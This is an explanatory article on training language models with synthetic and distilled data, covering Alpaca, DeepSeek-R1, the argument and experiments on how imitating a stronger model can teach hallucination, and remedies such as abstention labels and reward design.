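# Training language models on the outputs of earlier models: hallucination, selection and model collapse

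## What training on another model's outputs means

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train one by adjusting its numerical parameters until it gives high probability to the text in a training set. For most of the field's history, people wrote that text. Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote, in whole or in part. In *Lecture 7* of a course on language-model training, Lambert points out that models now supply prompts, answers to prompts, judgements of which answer is better, and checks on whether an answer is right. Researchers have found that such data improves the next model in some settings and damages it in others, and telling these settings apart takes some knowledge of how training works.

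### The stages of training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To write, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text $y$ is the product of the steps:

$$p_\theta(y) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

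Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Training on the text means changing $\theta$ to lower the loss, $-\log p_\theta(y)$. The loss is near zero when the model assigns high probability to every token in the text, and very large when it assigns almost none to even one of them.

Pretraining applies this loss to raw text, mostly web pages, books and code, and every token contributes to it. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on a later model. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer prompts. When Wang, Kordi and colleagues gave instructions to the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Self-Instruct* (2022), the model usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop.

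Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss but trains on prompts paired with responses. The loss is computed only on the response tokens, with the prompt as context. This teaches the model "to respond, not just continue text", as Lambert writes in *Course Prereqs*. The calculation is the same whether a person or a program wrote the response.

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it writes itself rather than imitating responses it is given. An outside scorer, such as a set of software tests or a second model that predicts human preferences, rates each response, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A response of thousands of tokens often receives a single score. Post-training refers to supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together.

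### Three routes into the training data

Model-written text gets into these stages by distillation, by self-training, or by accident.

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on responses from a teacher model, which is usually stronger. Stanford's Alpaca, described below, is the standard small example.

In self-training, a model learns from responses that it or its direct predecessor wrote. *Self-Instruct* is an early case. Wang and colleagues began with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and had it write new ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for the new tasks. Simple filters removed duplicates, malformed entries and instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 itself on the remaining 52,445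 instructions and their 82,439 worked examples. Its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for an OpenAI model trained with human annotations.

That is a large gain from rather poor data. When one author checked 200 of the examples, only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable. Wang and colleagues suggest that even the flawed examples were mostly in the right format or partly right. Such examples could still help, because the base model's problem was that it did not treat an instruction as something to carry out. The score they report measures word overlap with reference answers, so it gives little indication of whether the tuned model stated more falsehoods than before.

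Anyone who crawls the web for pretraining data collects some outputs of other models, even without intending to. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share is growing faster each year. DeepSeek reports that it trained the base version of DeepSeek-V3 only on plain web pages and e-books, with no deliberate synthetic data, but noticed that some of the pages contained many answers by OpenAI models. The company concedes that its model may have acquired knowledge from those models indirectly. This is in effect unintentional distillation, and the developer does not know which model wrote a given passage, what prompt it answered, or whether anyone checked it.

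A single system can combine all of these. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, started from the same base model, which had been trained on the web answers. For the main round of supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples by sampling several responses per prompt from an earlier checkpoint of R1 and keeping only the correct ones. This is self-training with a filter. About 200,000 more examples covered other tasks, such as writing and factual questions. For these, DeepSeek reused material from DeepSeek-V3 and had that model write out reasoning for some of the tasks. DeepSeek then distilled the reasoning ability into smaller models.

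### The basic recipe: Stanford Alpaca

In distillation by text, a teacher model responds to prompts, and the developer fine-tunes a student model on the prompt-response pairs. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) showed how little this costs. They fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on responses from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that outsiders could query for a fee but not download.

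For the prompts, they simplified the *Self-Instruct* procedure. They showed text-davinci-003 samples of the procedure's 175 seed tasks and had it write more tasks, along with the answers. This produced about 52,000 examples for less than $500. Each has an instruction, an optional input and a response. For instance, the instruction might be "Name the capital of this country", the input "Tanzania" and the response "Dodoma". Fine-tuning LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

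Five of Alpaca's developers then compared its answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was small, the judges were rating their own system, and a preference for one answer over another is weak evidence of how many facts either model holds. Still, for about $600, a base model that could barely follow instructions had become hard to tell from a commercial assistant on everyday requests such as writing an email.

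It also took over the teacher's habits. Alpaca's answers were shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003 wrote short answers. And it made things up. Taori and colleagues call hallucination a common failure of the model, "even compared to text-davinci-003", and their example is the capital of Tanzania, which Alpaca gave as Dar es Salaam. (That city was the capital until 1974.)

Some of the errors were probably in the data already. The filters in *Self-Instruct* catch repetition and bad formatting but don't test whether an answer is true. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, later had ChatGPT grade all 52,002 examples for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 5, and only 9,229 scored 4.5 or higher. ChatGPT's grades are fallible, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that most of the examples fell short of a strict standard.

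### What the student's loss measures

The word "distillation" has two meanings. In everyday use it means training one model on another's outputs, as with Alpaca. In the older technical sense the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities: at each position it sees the weight that the teacher gave to every token in the vocabulary, and not just the token that came out. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, connected the two while they were compressing translation systems. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a complete response, $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_\theta$ for the student's. Their sequence-level loss is

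$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every possible response, which makes it impossible to compute. (With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{50}$ responses of ten tokens.) But it is also an average, namely the average of $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from the teacher, and an average can be estimated from samples:

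$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Each term on the right is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on one teacher response, so a developer who samples text from a teacher and fine-tunes on it is doing sequence-level distillation. This doesn't require seeing the teacher's probabilities, so anyone who can buy a model's outputs can distil from it.

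What the loss pulls the student towards becomes clear after adding and subtracting $\sum_y q \log q$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x)}_{H(q)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)}$$

The first part, $H(q)$, is the teacher's entropy, which measures how much its responses vary. Training the student cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, also known as the forward KL. It is the average, over responses written by the teacher, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the teacher and its probability under the student. It is zero only when the two models give every response the same probability. Because the entropy is fixed, fine-tuning on sampled teacher text can lower the loss only by lowering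 the forward KL.

Suppose that, when asked for the capital of Tanzania, the teacher answers "Dodoma" with probability 0.9 and "Dar es Salaam" with probability 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.693, of which 0.325 is the teacher's entropy and 0.368 is the divergence. Training can at best remove the divergence, after which the student names the wrong city one time in ten, as the teacher does. A student that answers "Dodoma" with probability 0.999 is almost always right, yet its divergence from the teacher is 0.367, almost the same as the guessing student's. The forward KL heavily penalises low probability on anything the teacher sometimes writes, including errors, and does not measure whether an answer is true.

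The reverse KL averages over the student's responses instead, and penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates the difference with a teacher distribution that has two peaks and a student that can form only one. Under the forward KL, the student spreads over both peaks and puts extra probability in the gap between them, where the teacher has little. Under the reverse KL, it covers one peak and misses the other. This is only an analogy for language models, but it suggests how a student too small to match its teacher could produce text the teacher rarely would.

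Fine-tuning is exactly linked to the forward KL only when the data are plain, unfiltered samples, and real pipelines often use something else. Kim and Rush searched for the teacher's most probable translation and trained on that alone, instead of sampling. In their German–English system, a translation found by the simplest version of this search had, on average, only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Discarding some of the responses also changes the target. If a developer deletes "Dar es Salaam" from the Tanzania data, the student that minimizes the loss always answers "Dodoma" and is more accurate than its teacher.

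Another mismatch is that during fine-tuning the student predicts each token after text the teacher wrote, but in use it continues from its own text, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write the response while the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities as well as new text from the student throughout training. The extra work may not always be worthwhile. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter ones on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, and varied separately who wrote the text and which KL they minimised. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. Under the forward KL, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% whoever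 wrote the text; under the reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%. Student-written text did help on harder variants of the arithmetic task. The models were small and the tasks narrow, but in that setting the older method of training on the teacher's text worked well.

### The change of opinion since 2023

Weeks after Alpaca appeared, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that its recipe could teach a student model to state facts it does not know, as The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models* reported. By 2026 the same recipe had become standard. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that synthetic data "has largely won" for supervised fine-tuning, and that stronger models now write better responses than most people can at scale. Developers still use the loss that Kim and Rush wrote down, so either the warning was wrong or something else has changed: the teacher,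 the responses developers keep, or the student's own knowledge. A separate worry is model collapse, the loss of rare content when developers repeat the process over many rounds.

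## Why copying a stronger chat model can teach a weaker one to make things up

Schulman's warning about Alpaca applied an older argument to a new case. Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, had made it about human demonstrators. Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce what an expert did, and supervised fine-tuning is one form of it. The expert often acts on information that the model lacks. Write $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for a fact that only the expert knows, and $y$ for the response. The expert writes from $q(y \mid x, z)$. The model has only $x$, so the closest it can come is an average over the values that $z$ might take:

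$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $p(z \mid x)$ is the model's own estimate of how likely each value of $z$ is. Drawing a response from this average amounts to first drawing a value of $z$, then writing what the expert would have written if that value were true. In effect, the model guesses the missing fact and answers as confidently as someone who had checked it. Gao was particularly worried that nothing in the response shows that the model guessed.

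### The argument step by step

Schulman gave the language-model version in a 2023 talk, which The Decoder reported, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg explained it more fully in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). The premise is that pretraining stores facts in the model's parameters, while fine-tuning, which uses far less data, mainly teaches the model how to use them. Schulman pictured the facts as a graph inside the network, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. In this sense, a model "knows" a fact if a suitable prompt gets it to produce that fact before fine-tuning.

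The second premise is that the fine-tuning loss pushes the student towards the given answer whether or not it had already learned the fact. The student learns something different in each case.

Suppose the training data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "Sci-Fi". A student that already has this fact learns to retrieve and state it, which is the behaviour the developer wants.

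Now suppose the question is what the spin-off film about Han Solo is called, and the answer, *Solo*, never appeared in the student's earlier training. The student may memorise this one pair, which Goldberg regards as harmless but not much use, since nobody fine-tunes a model to answer the training questions. Or it may learn something that carries over to other questions, which can only be the habit of producing a plausible title when asked for one. So the better the training generalises from such examples, the more it teaches the student to make things up.

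Conversely, if the teacher responds "I don't know" to a question the student could answer, the student learns to withhold that answer.

A developer could delete every error from the data and still have this problem. *Solo*, for example, is the right answer. (Alpaca's data did contain errors, but that is a separate defect.) Suppose a teacher correctly answers 1,000 questions about which US state a small town is in, and the student can already answer 600 of them. For the other 400, the student has little to use except the wording of the question. Unless it memorises those answers one by one, it gets the lowest loss by giving each state a probability equal to its share of the 400. If 40 of the answers are "Texas", Texas gets a probability of 0.1. When asked about a town that wasn't in its training data, this student names a state and is usually wrong. It almost never answers "I don't know",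 because none of the responses it was trained on did.

Goldberg argued that a publicly available base model probably holds a different set of facts from OpenAI's models, so training it on their answers (distillation) will encourage it to invent some facts and perhaps to withhold others. Schulman used the same reasoning to warn about Alpaca, and Gudibande and colleagues mentioned the conjecture in their 2023 study of models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Goldberg limited the argument to questions that the model has to answer from memory. The problem does not arise in the same way when the model summarises a supplied document or writes a story.

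Readers of Goldberg's post raised two good objections. The first was that fine-tuning usually changes parameters throughout the network, so the student could store the new fact as it does in pretraining. The second was that OpenAI's published results for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were the opposite of what his argument predicted. The model hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than before it, and more again after reinforcement learning, though another reader replied that this increase held only for the largest model. The InstructGPT results are not conclusive, because OpenAI did not vary how many of the training facts the model already knew. But the objectors were right that in April 2023 the argument had very little experimental support.

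### A student trained on a larger model's labels

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested the distillation version directly, using two of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They asked both models the training questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. If a model's response contained an accepted answer, the fine-tuning target was the correct answer; otherwise, it was "I don't know". This gave them two training sets with the same questions, one based on which questions the 7B model answered correctly and the other on which the 13B model did. Apart from a few errors in TriviaQA itself, every factual answer in both sets was true.

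They then fine-tuned the 7B model on each set and tested it on 17,524 questions it had not seen in training. The error rates below are the share of answers that were wrong, excluding "I don't know" responses.

| Passes over the data | Own labels: wrong | Own labels: correct | Own labels: error rate | 13B labels: wrong | 13B labels: correct | 13B labels: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 675 | 7,205 | 8.6% | 1,168 | 8,390 | 12.2% |
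| 2 | 1,072 | 7,019 | 13.2% | 1,546 | 7,904 | 16.4% |
| 3 | 704 | 7,362 | 8.7% | 1,459 | 7,495 | 16.3% |
| 4 | 643 | 7,016 | 8.4% | 2,150 | 7,887 | 21.4% |
| 5 | 426 | 6,614 | 6.1% | 1,134 | 7,475 | 13.2% |

The student with the larger model's labels gave more wrong answers every time, and a larger share of its answers were wrong. Wee and Baghdadi take this as confirming the hypothesis. However, it also gave more correct answers every time. After five passes it answered 1,569 more questions than the student with its own labels, and on balance 861 of these were right and 708 wrong. Whether that is a bad trade depends on the cost of an error. If a wrong answer does about 1.2 times as much harm as a right one does good, the two students come out even. (The break-even point moves around a lot between passes, from 0.2 to 2.4, so I wouldn't read much into any one of them.)

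There is also a confound, which Wee and Baghdadi mention. The 13B model knew more of the answers, so its training set had fewer "I don't know" labels. A student that sees fewer of these labels will abstain less often, and so will get more questions right and more wrong, which is the pattern in the table. The experiment can't separate the effect of labels that don't fit the student's knowledge from the effect of having fewer "I don't know" labels.

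In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) sampled 12 responses from Llama 2 7B to each TriviaQA question and used the number of wrong responses to score how unfamiliar the question was. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model. The first was trained on the true answer to every question. The second was trained on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions and the true answer for the rest. The third had as many "I don't know" labels as the second, but assigned regardless of familiarity, so comparing the two shows the effect of which questions get that label.

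The first version mostly gave wrong answers to new, unfamiliar questions, even though it too had been trained only on true answers. The second said "I don't know" more often as the questions got less familiar. The third said it at about the same rate however familiar the question was. So it matters which questions get the labels, not just how many do. This supports the mismatch argument, though labels placed without regard to familiarity are a much cruder mismatch than the 13B model's labels, many of which must have fitted the 7B model too.

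Kang and colleagues also tested whether a student falls back on the typical answer to the training questions it couldn't answer, as in the small-towns example. They fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions with options A to D, where the right answer to unfamiliar questions was B half the time and C the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. When the unfamiliar training answers were spread over all four letters, the model's guesses were too.

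### When learning new facts damages old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran what became the standard experiment on unknown facts in fine-tuning. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions built from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking the model's top answer and 16 random samples each time. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, which was the case for about 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on separate questions.

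The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 passes, when accuracy on new questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and at that point deleting the unknown examples from the data made almost no difference. The damage came with further training. A linear fit across all the runs gives its size:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

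where $|D|$ is the number of training examples and the two $N$s count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. Each unknown fact learned costs about as much accuracy as a known one adds. In the most extreme case, where all the training facts were unknown and training ran for 50 passes, accuracy on test facts that the model had originally known best fell to 55.8%, from 95.6% at the early stopping point.

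A lack of knowledge doesn't easily explain that last result, because the base model had answered those test questions correctly every time. Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was learning to produce answers that weren't based on its knowledge, as Schulman had argued. A more mundane possibility is that the new facts overwrote old ones.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the effect by training Qwen 2.5, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. The model's accuracy on held-out facts it had known well peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. There was no such fall when the unknown facts were left out of the training data.

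Next they made up facts of the form "this place is in this country", using real countries and two kinds of invented place names. Some names recombined real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The training was otherwise the same, and the model learned all the invented facts in both conditions. With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out facts dropped by 39 points. With random identifiers, it dropped by between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

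Kaplan and colleagues argue that if the damage came from learning to answer regardless of knowledge, the kind of name shouldn't matter, since every invented fact was equally unknown. The result also tells against the idea that the model runs out of room, because a million facts with random identifiers take up room too. Their preferred explanation is interference between similar facts. They sketch it by treating the model as a memory in which each subject has an internal representation $k$, a list of numbers, and each answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. A training step on a new fact with answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by

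$$\Delta s_y(\text{old}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two lists of numbers point the same way. The last factor decides which old facts suffer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents the two names similarly. A random identifier overlaps much less with Milan, so the same step does less harm there.

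The model is meant to predict only which conditions do more damage, and its predicted order was correct. With 10,000 facts and four kinds of names, ranging from random identifiers to fully name-like ones, the losses rose with the names' similarity to real cities inside the base model, from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points.

I find this convincing as an account of forgetting, but it doesn't refute most of Schulman's argument. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Schulman's main claim was about whether the student admits when it has no answer, and a test set made up entirely of known facts can't show a failure to do so. Even for known facts, the results don't fully rule out learned guessing. A model could learn to guess about things with city-like names, yet not carry the habit over from strings like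 "Loc_fcfb46ee" to real cities. But the evidence on representations makes interference the more likely explanation.

A student of a stronger teacher therefore faces two hazards, which probably arise at different times. The student forgets as it learns the new facts, which takes many training passes. It can start guessing without memorising them, and in Wee and Baghdadi's results the error rate is already higher after a single pass.

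### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. This works well against forgetting but probably does little to reduce guessing. Gekhman and colleagues add that a developer who fine-tunes on many tasks at once may not find one stopping point that suits every task.

Another remedy is to train only on facts that the student already knows. When Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown facts, the model lost very little accuracy even after 50 passes through the training data. Surprisingly, a model trained only on facts it had answered correctly some of the time did better on the full test (43.6%) than one trained only on facts it had always answered correctly (40.5%). The gain came mostly on test questions that the model had also answered correctly only some of the time. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 applied the general idea by aligning their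 fine-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

Finding out what the student knows is difficult. The test Gekhman and colleagues used takes 170 model calls per fact, and they made more than 15 million calls in all. The test also assumes a question with one short answer. A typical chat response contains many facts, and the researchers left sorting these for later work. A developer can get some of the benefit by having the student write its own training responses, which are less likely to contain facts it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues that is consistent with this. A model became less factual when it was trained on responses from a version of itself with access to retrieved documents, even though such access would normally make the responses better.

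Removing every unknown fact may not be necessary. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented biographies and varied which attributes, such as a person's university or year of birth, were new. When every training example for one attribute was unknown, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people the model had already learned about. A small number of unknown examples did much less harm if the data still included known examples of the same attribute. Dang and colleagues trace the damage to attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens. After training on unknown facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name when producing the answer. Adding a small amount of known data near the end of training restored much of that weight and the accuracy. This suggests that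 the worst case for distillation is a topic on which the teacher has learned many facts that are all new to the student.

Sometimes the developer does want the student to learn new facts. For this, Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation, which in their sense is a way of restraining fine-tuning and involves no newly written text. They train the model for one pass on known facts, freeze a copy of it, and then train on all the data with an added penalty. Slightly simplified, the loss is

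$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\theta_1} \,\|\, p_\theta\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second is the forward KL from distillation, with the frozen copy $\theta_1$ as the teacher, computed at each token of the training examples and weighted by $\lambda$. It penalises the student for changing its other predictions but still lets it learn the new answers. Adding this term reduced the drop on held-out facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model scored within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts. Penalising changes to the parameters themselves worked much less well.

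Where new facts are unwanted, they found it was enough to update only the attention layers and freeze the rest. The model then learned the question-and-answer format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the held-out facts.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried both methods on 15,000 of the Alpaca examples, which is closer to real practice. On held-out facts, ordinary fine-tuning ended 7.4 points below the peak, self-distillation 1.7 points below and attention-only training 0.9. Ordinary fine-tuning ended only 2.6 points below where the model started, so forgetting is a real but modest problem on this kind of data. On a test of instruction following, self-distillation did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning and attention-only training slightly worse.

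These methods protect the student's existing knowledge, but it also needs examples of abstention to learn to decline questions it can't answer. Schulman thought that supervised fine-tuning could teach a model to express uncertainty but not when to do so, because whoever writes the data can't see which facts the model has learned. For short factual questions, developers can find out by testing the student first, as Wee and Baghdadi did. Gekhman and colleagues used "I don't know" as the training answer for questions on facts the model hadn't learned, which made up half the dataset. At the early stopping point, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. It was still 61.8% after 50 passes through the data, by which point the accuracy of the model trained on the original answers had dropped to 38.8%.

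With that improvement, however, the model answered only 58.7% of the questions. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 36 right and 22 wrong, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong before. For most purposes, the drop in wrong answers outweighs the loss of seven correct ones. Similarly, the LLaMA student trained on its own labels declined to answer 60% of the test questions after five passes.

Reinforcement learning lets a developer set the level of caution through the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns $r$, a wrong one costs $c$, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $pr - (1-p)c$ from answering, so answering pays only when

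$$p > \frac{c}{r + c}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that ordinary post-training has much the same flaw because it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. The paper proposes a negative score for errors and zero for expressing uncertainty. Kang and colleagues tried both kinds of scoring on Llama 2 7B. When they gave 2 points for a correct answer and minus 3 for either a wrong answer or abstaining, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When they changed the score for abstaining to zero, which puts the threshold at 0.6, it increasingly abstained.

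This is roughly what Schulman and Goldberg had recommended, but both saw obstacles. Reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it, so Goldberg suggested starting with some supervised examples. Schulman pointed out that OpenAI's reward model at the time learned only which of two responses people preferred, so it didn't measure how much worse a false statement was than an admission of ignorance. That may be part of why reinforcement learning hadn't reduced hallucination in InstructGPT.

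Long responses need a reward model that can judge many claims at once, and the same knowledge mismatch can arise in that model. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models, using scores from an automatic fact-checker. The first, based on Llama 2 7B, was trained on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. These texts included true statements that the reward model could not verify, so it learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. The second was trained on texts written by Llama 2 7B itself, where unfamiliar claims were mostly false, so it learned to give them low scores. After reinforcement learning with the first reward model, 53% of the claims in the student's biographies and 54% of those in its plot summaries were true. With the second, 64% and 80% were true.

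## What passes from teacher to student: style, reasoning, facts and hidden traits

A teacher model's response contains facts and has a tone and a layout. It may also show how to work through a problem, and it can carry traits of the teacher that no reader would notice. Student models learn some of these much more easily than others.

### Style

In 2023 several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, tested such claims by fine-tuning GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Most of this output came from conversations that users had posted online, so it covered whatever those users had asked about.

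About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the 13B student's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the students did worse than their base models on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions about topics in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31% on the same test.

| Training data | 7B accuracy | 13B accuracy |
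|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT examples resembling the test | 22% | 27% |

Training on more of the broad data didn't improve results on this test or on exam questions, code and maths, but using a larger base model improved all of them.

The raters missed the problem because the students' answers looked correct. Before training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After 150 million tokens of training it did so in 81%, close to the 83% rate at which a second ChatGPT sample matched the first. The tone changed even faster. GPT-4, acting as a judge, found an authoritative tone in 57% of LLaMA's outputs before training and 99% after 20 million tokens. In one example, ChatGPT and the student both explained how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another, each with an opening paragraph, a numbered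 list and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but the student's was wrong throughout.

Spotting that takes expertise or time, and the crowd workers had little of either. Gudibande and colleagues had also removed coding prompts from the comparison because the workers couldn't review them reliably, so it left out one of the students' weak areas. GPT-4 showed the same trends as the human raters, so a model judge would not have solved the problem.

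The drop from 17% to 10% probably overstates how many facts the student lost. The test counts only exact matches with a short answer, which puts a model that has learned to chat at a disadvantage, and Gudibande and colleagues thought a mismatch of this kind caused the drops. Either way, the broad data added no measurable knowledge. The targeted data probably raised the score by teaching the student to answer this type of question briefly, using facts it already had, since its roughly 6,000 examples can't have contained many of the test answers.

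Copying style can still be useful. The students wrote less toxic text as training went on because they had learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests.

### Reasoning

Distillation has worked much better for reasoning. DeepSeek made small reasoning models by fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on the roughly 800,000 examples from its R1 pipeline, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The scores below are percentages from the paper *DeepSeek-R1*. AIME is a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

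| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The two 32B models started from the same base. DeepSeek trained one of them by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on maths, code and science, and it still finished well behind the one that had imitated R1. The smallest student had an uneven profile. It solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on the science questions, which require more background knowledge. (It also did worse at programming, so knowledge can't be the whole explanation.)

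Part of the difference from the 2023 results is scale. DeepSeek's examples average 5,355 tokens and total about 4.3 billion, nearly 30 times as many as in the largest ChatGPT dataset. About three quarters of the examples are maths and code, which makes the training closer to the targeted imitation that worked in 2023 than to the broad imitation that failed.

The other part is what a worked solution contains. One of DeepSeek's training examples comes down to finding the positive whole number $n$ for which $\sqrt{n^4 + 289}$ is also a whole number. The response calls the root $m$ and rearranges:

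$$m^2 - n^4 = 289 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad (m - n^2)(m + n^2) = 289$$

Since 289 is $17^2$, the two factors must be 1 and 289 or 17 and 17. The second pair would make $n$ zero, so the factors are 1 and 289. This gives $n^2 = 144$ and $n = 12$. The response then puts 12 back into the formula and gets 145.

A student trained only on the answer "12" could do little except memorise it. In the full solution, each line follows from earlier ones by algebra that the base model has mostly seen already. The student can lower its loss by learning techniques that also help with many other problems, such as factoring a difference of squares, ruling out a case or checking a result. An isolated fact, such as the title *Solo*, teaches no such techniques. Knowledge mismatch is also less likely with a worked solution, because the teacher writes down much of the information it uses.

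If this explanation is right, students should benefit even from solutions that teach them no new content. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model only on problems it had already mastered still substantially improved its reasoning. Training only on flawed reasoning worked nearly as well as the usual practice of keeping correct solutions to a wide range of problems. The paper concludes that students mainly learn patterns of reasoning. This fits Schulman's view that fine-tuning teaches a model how to use what it already knows.

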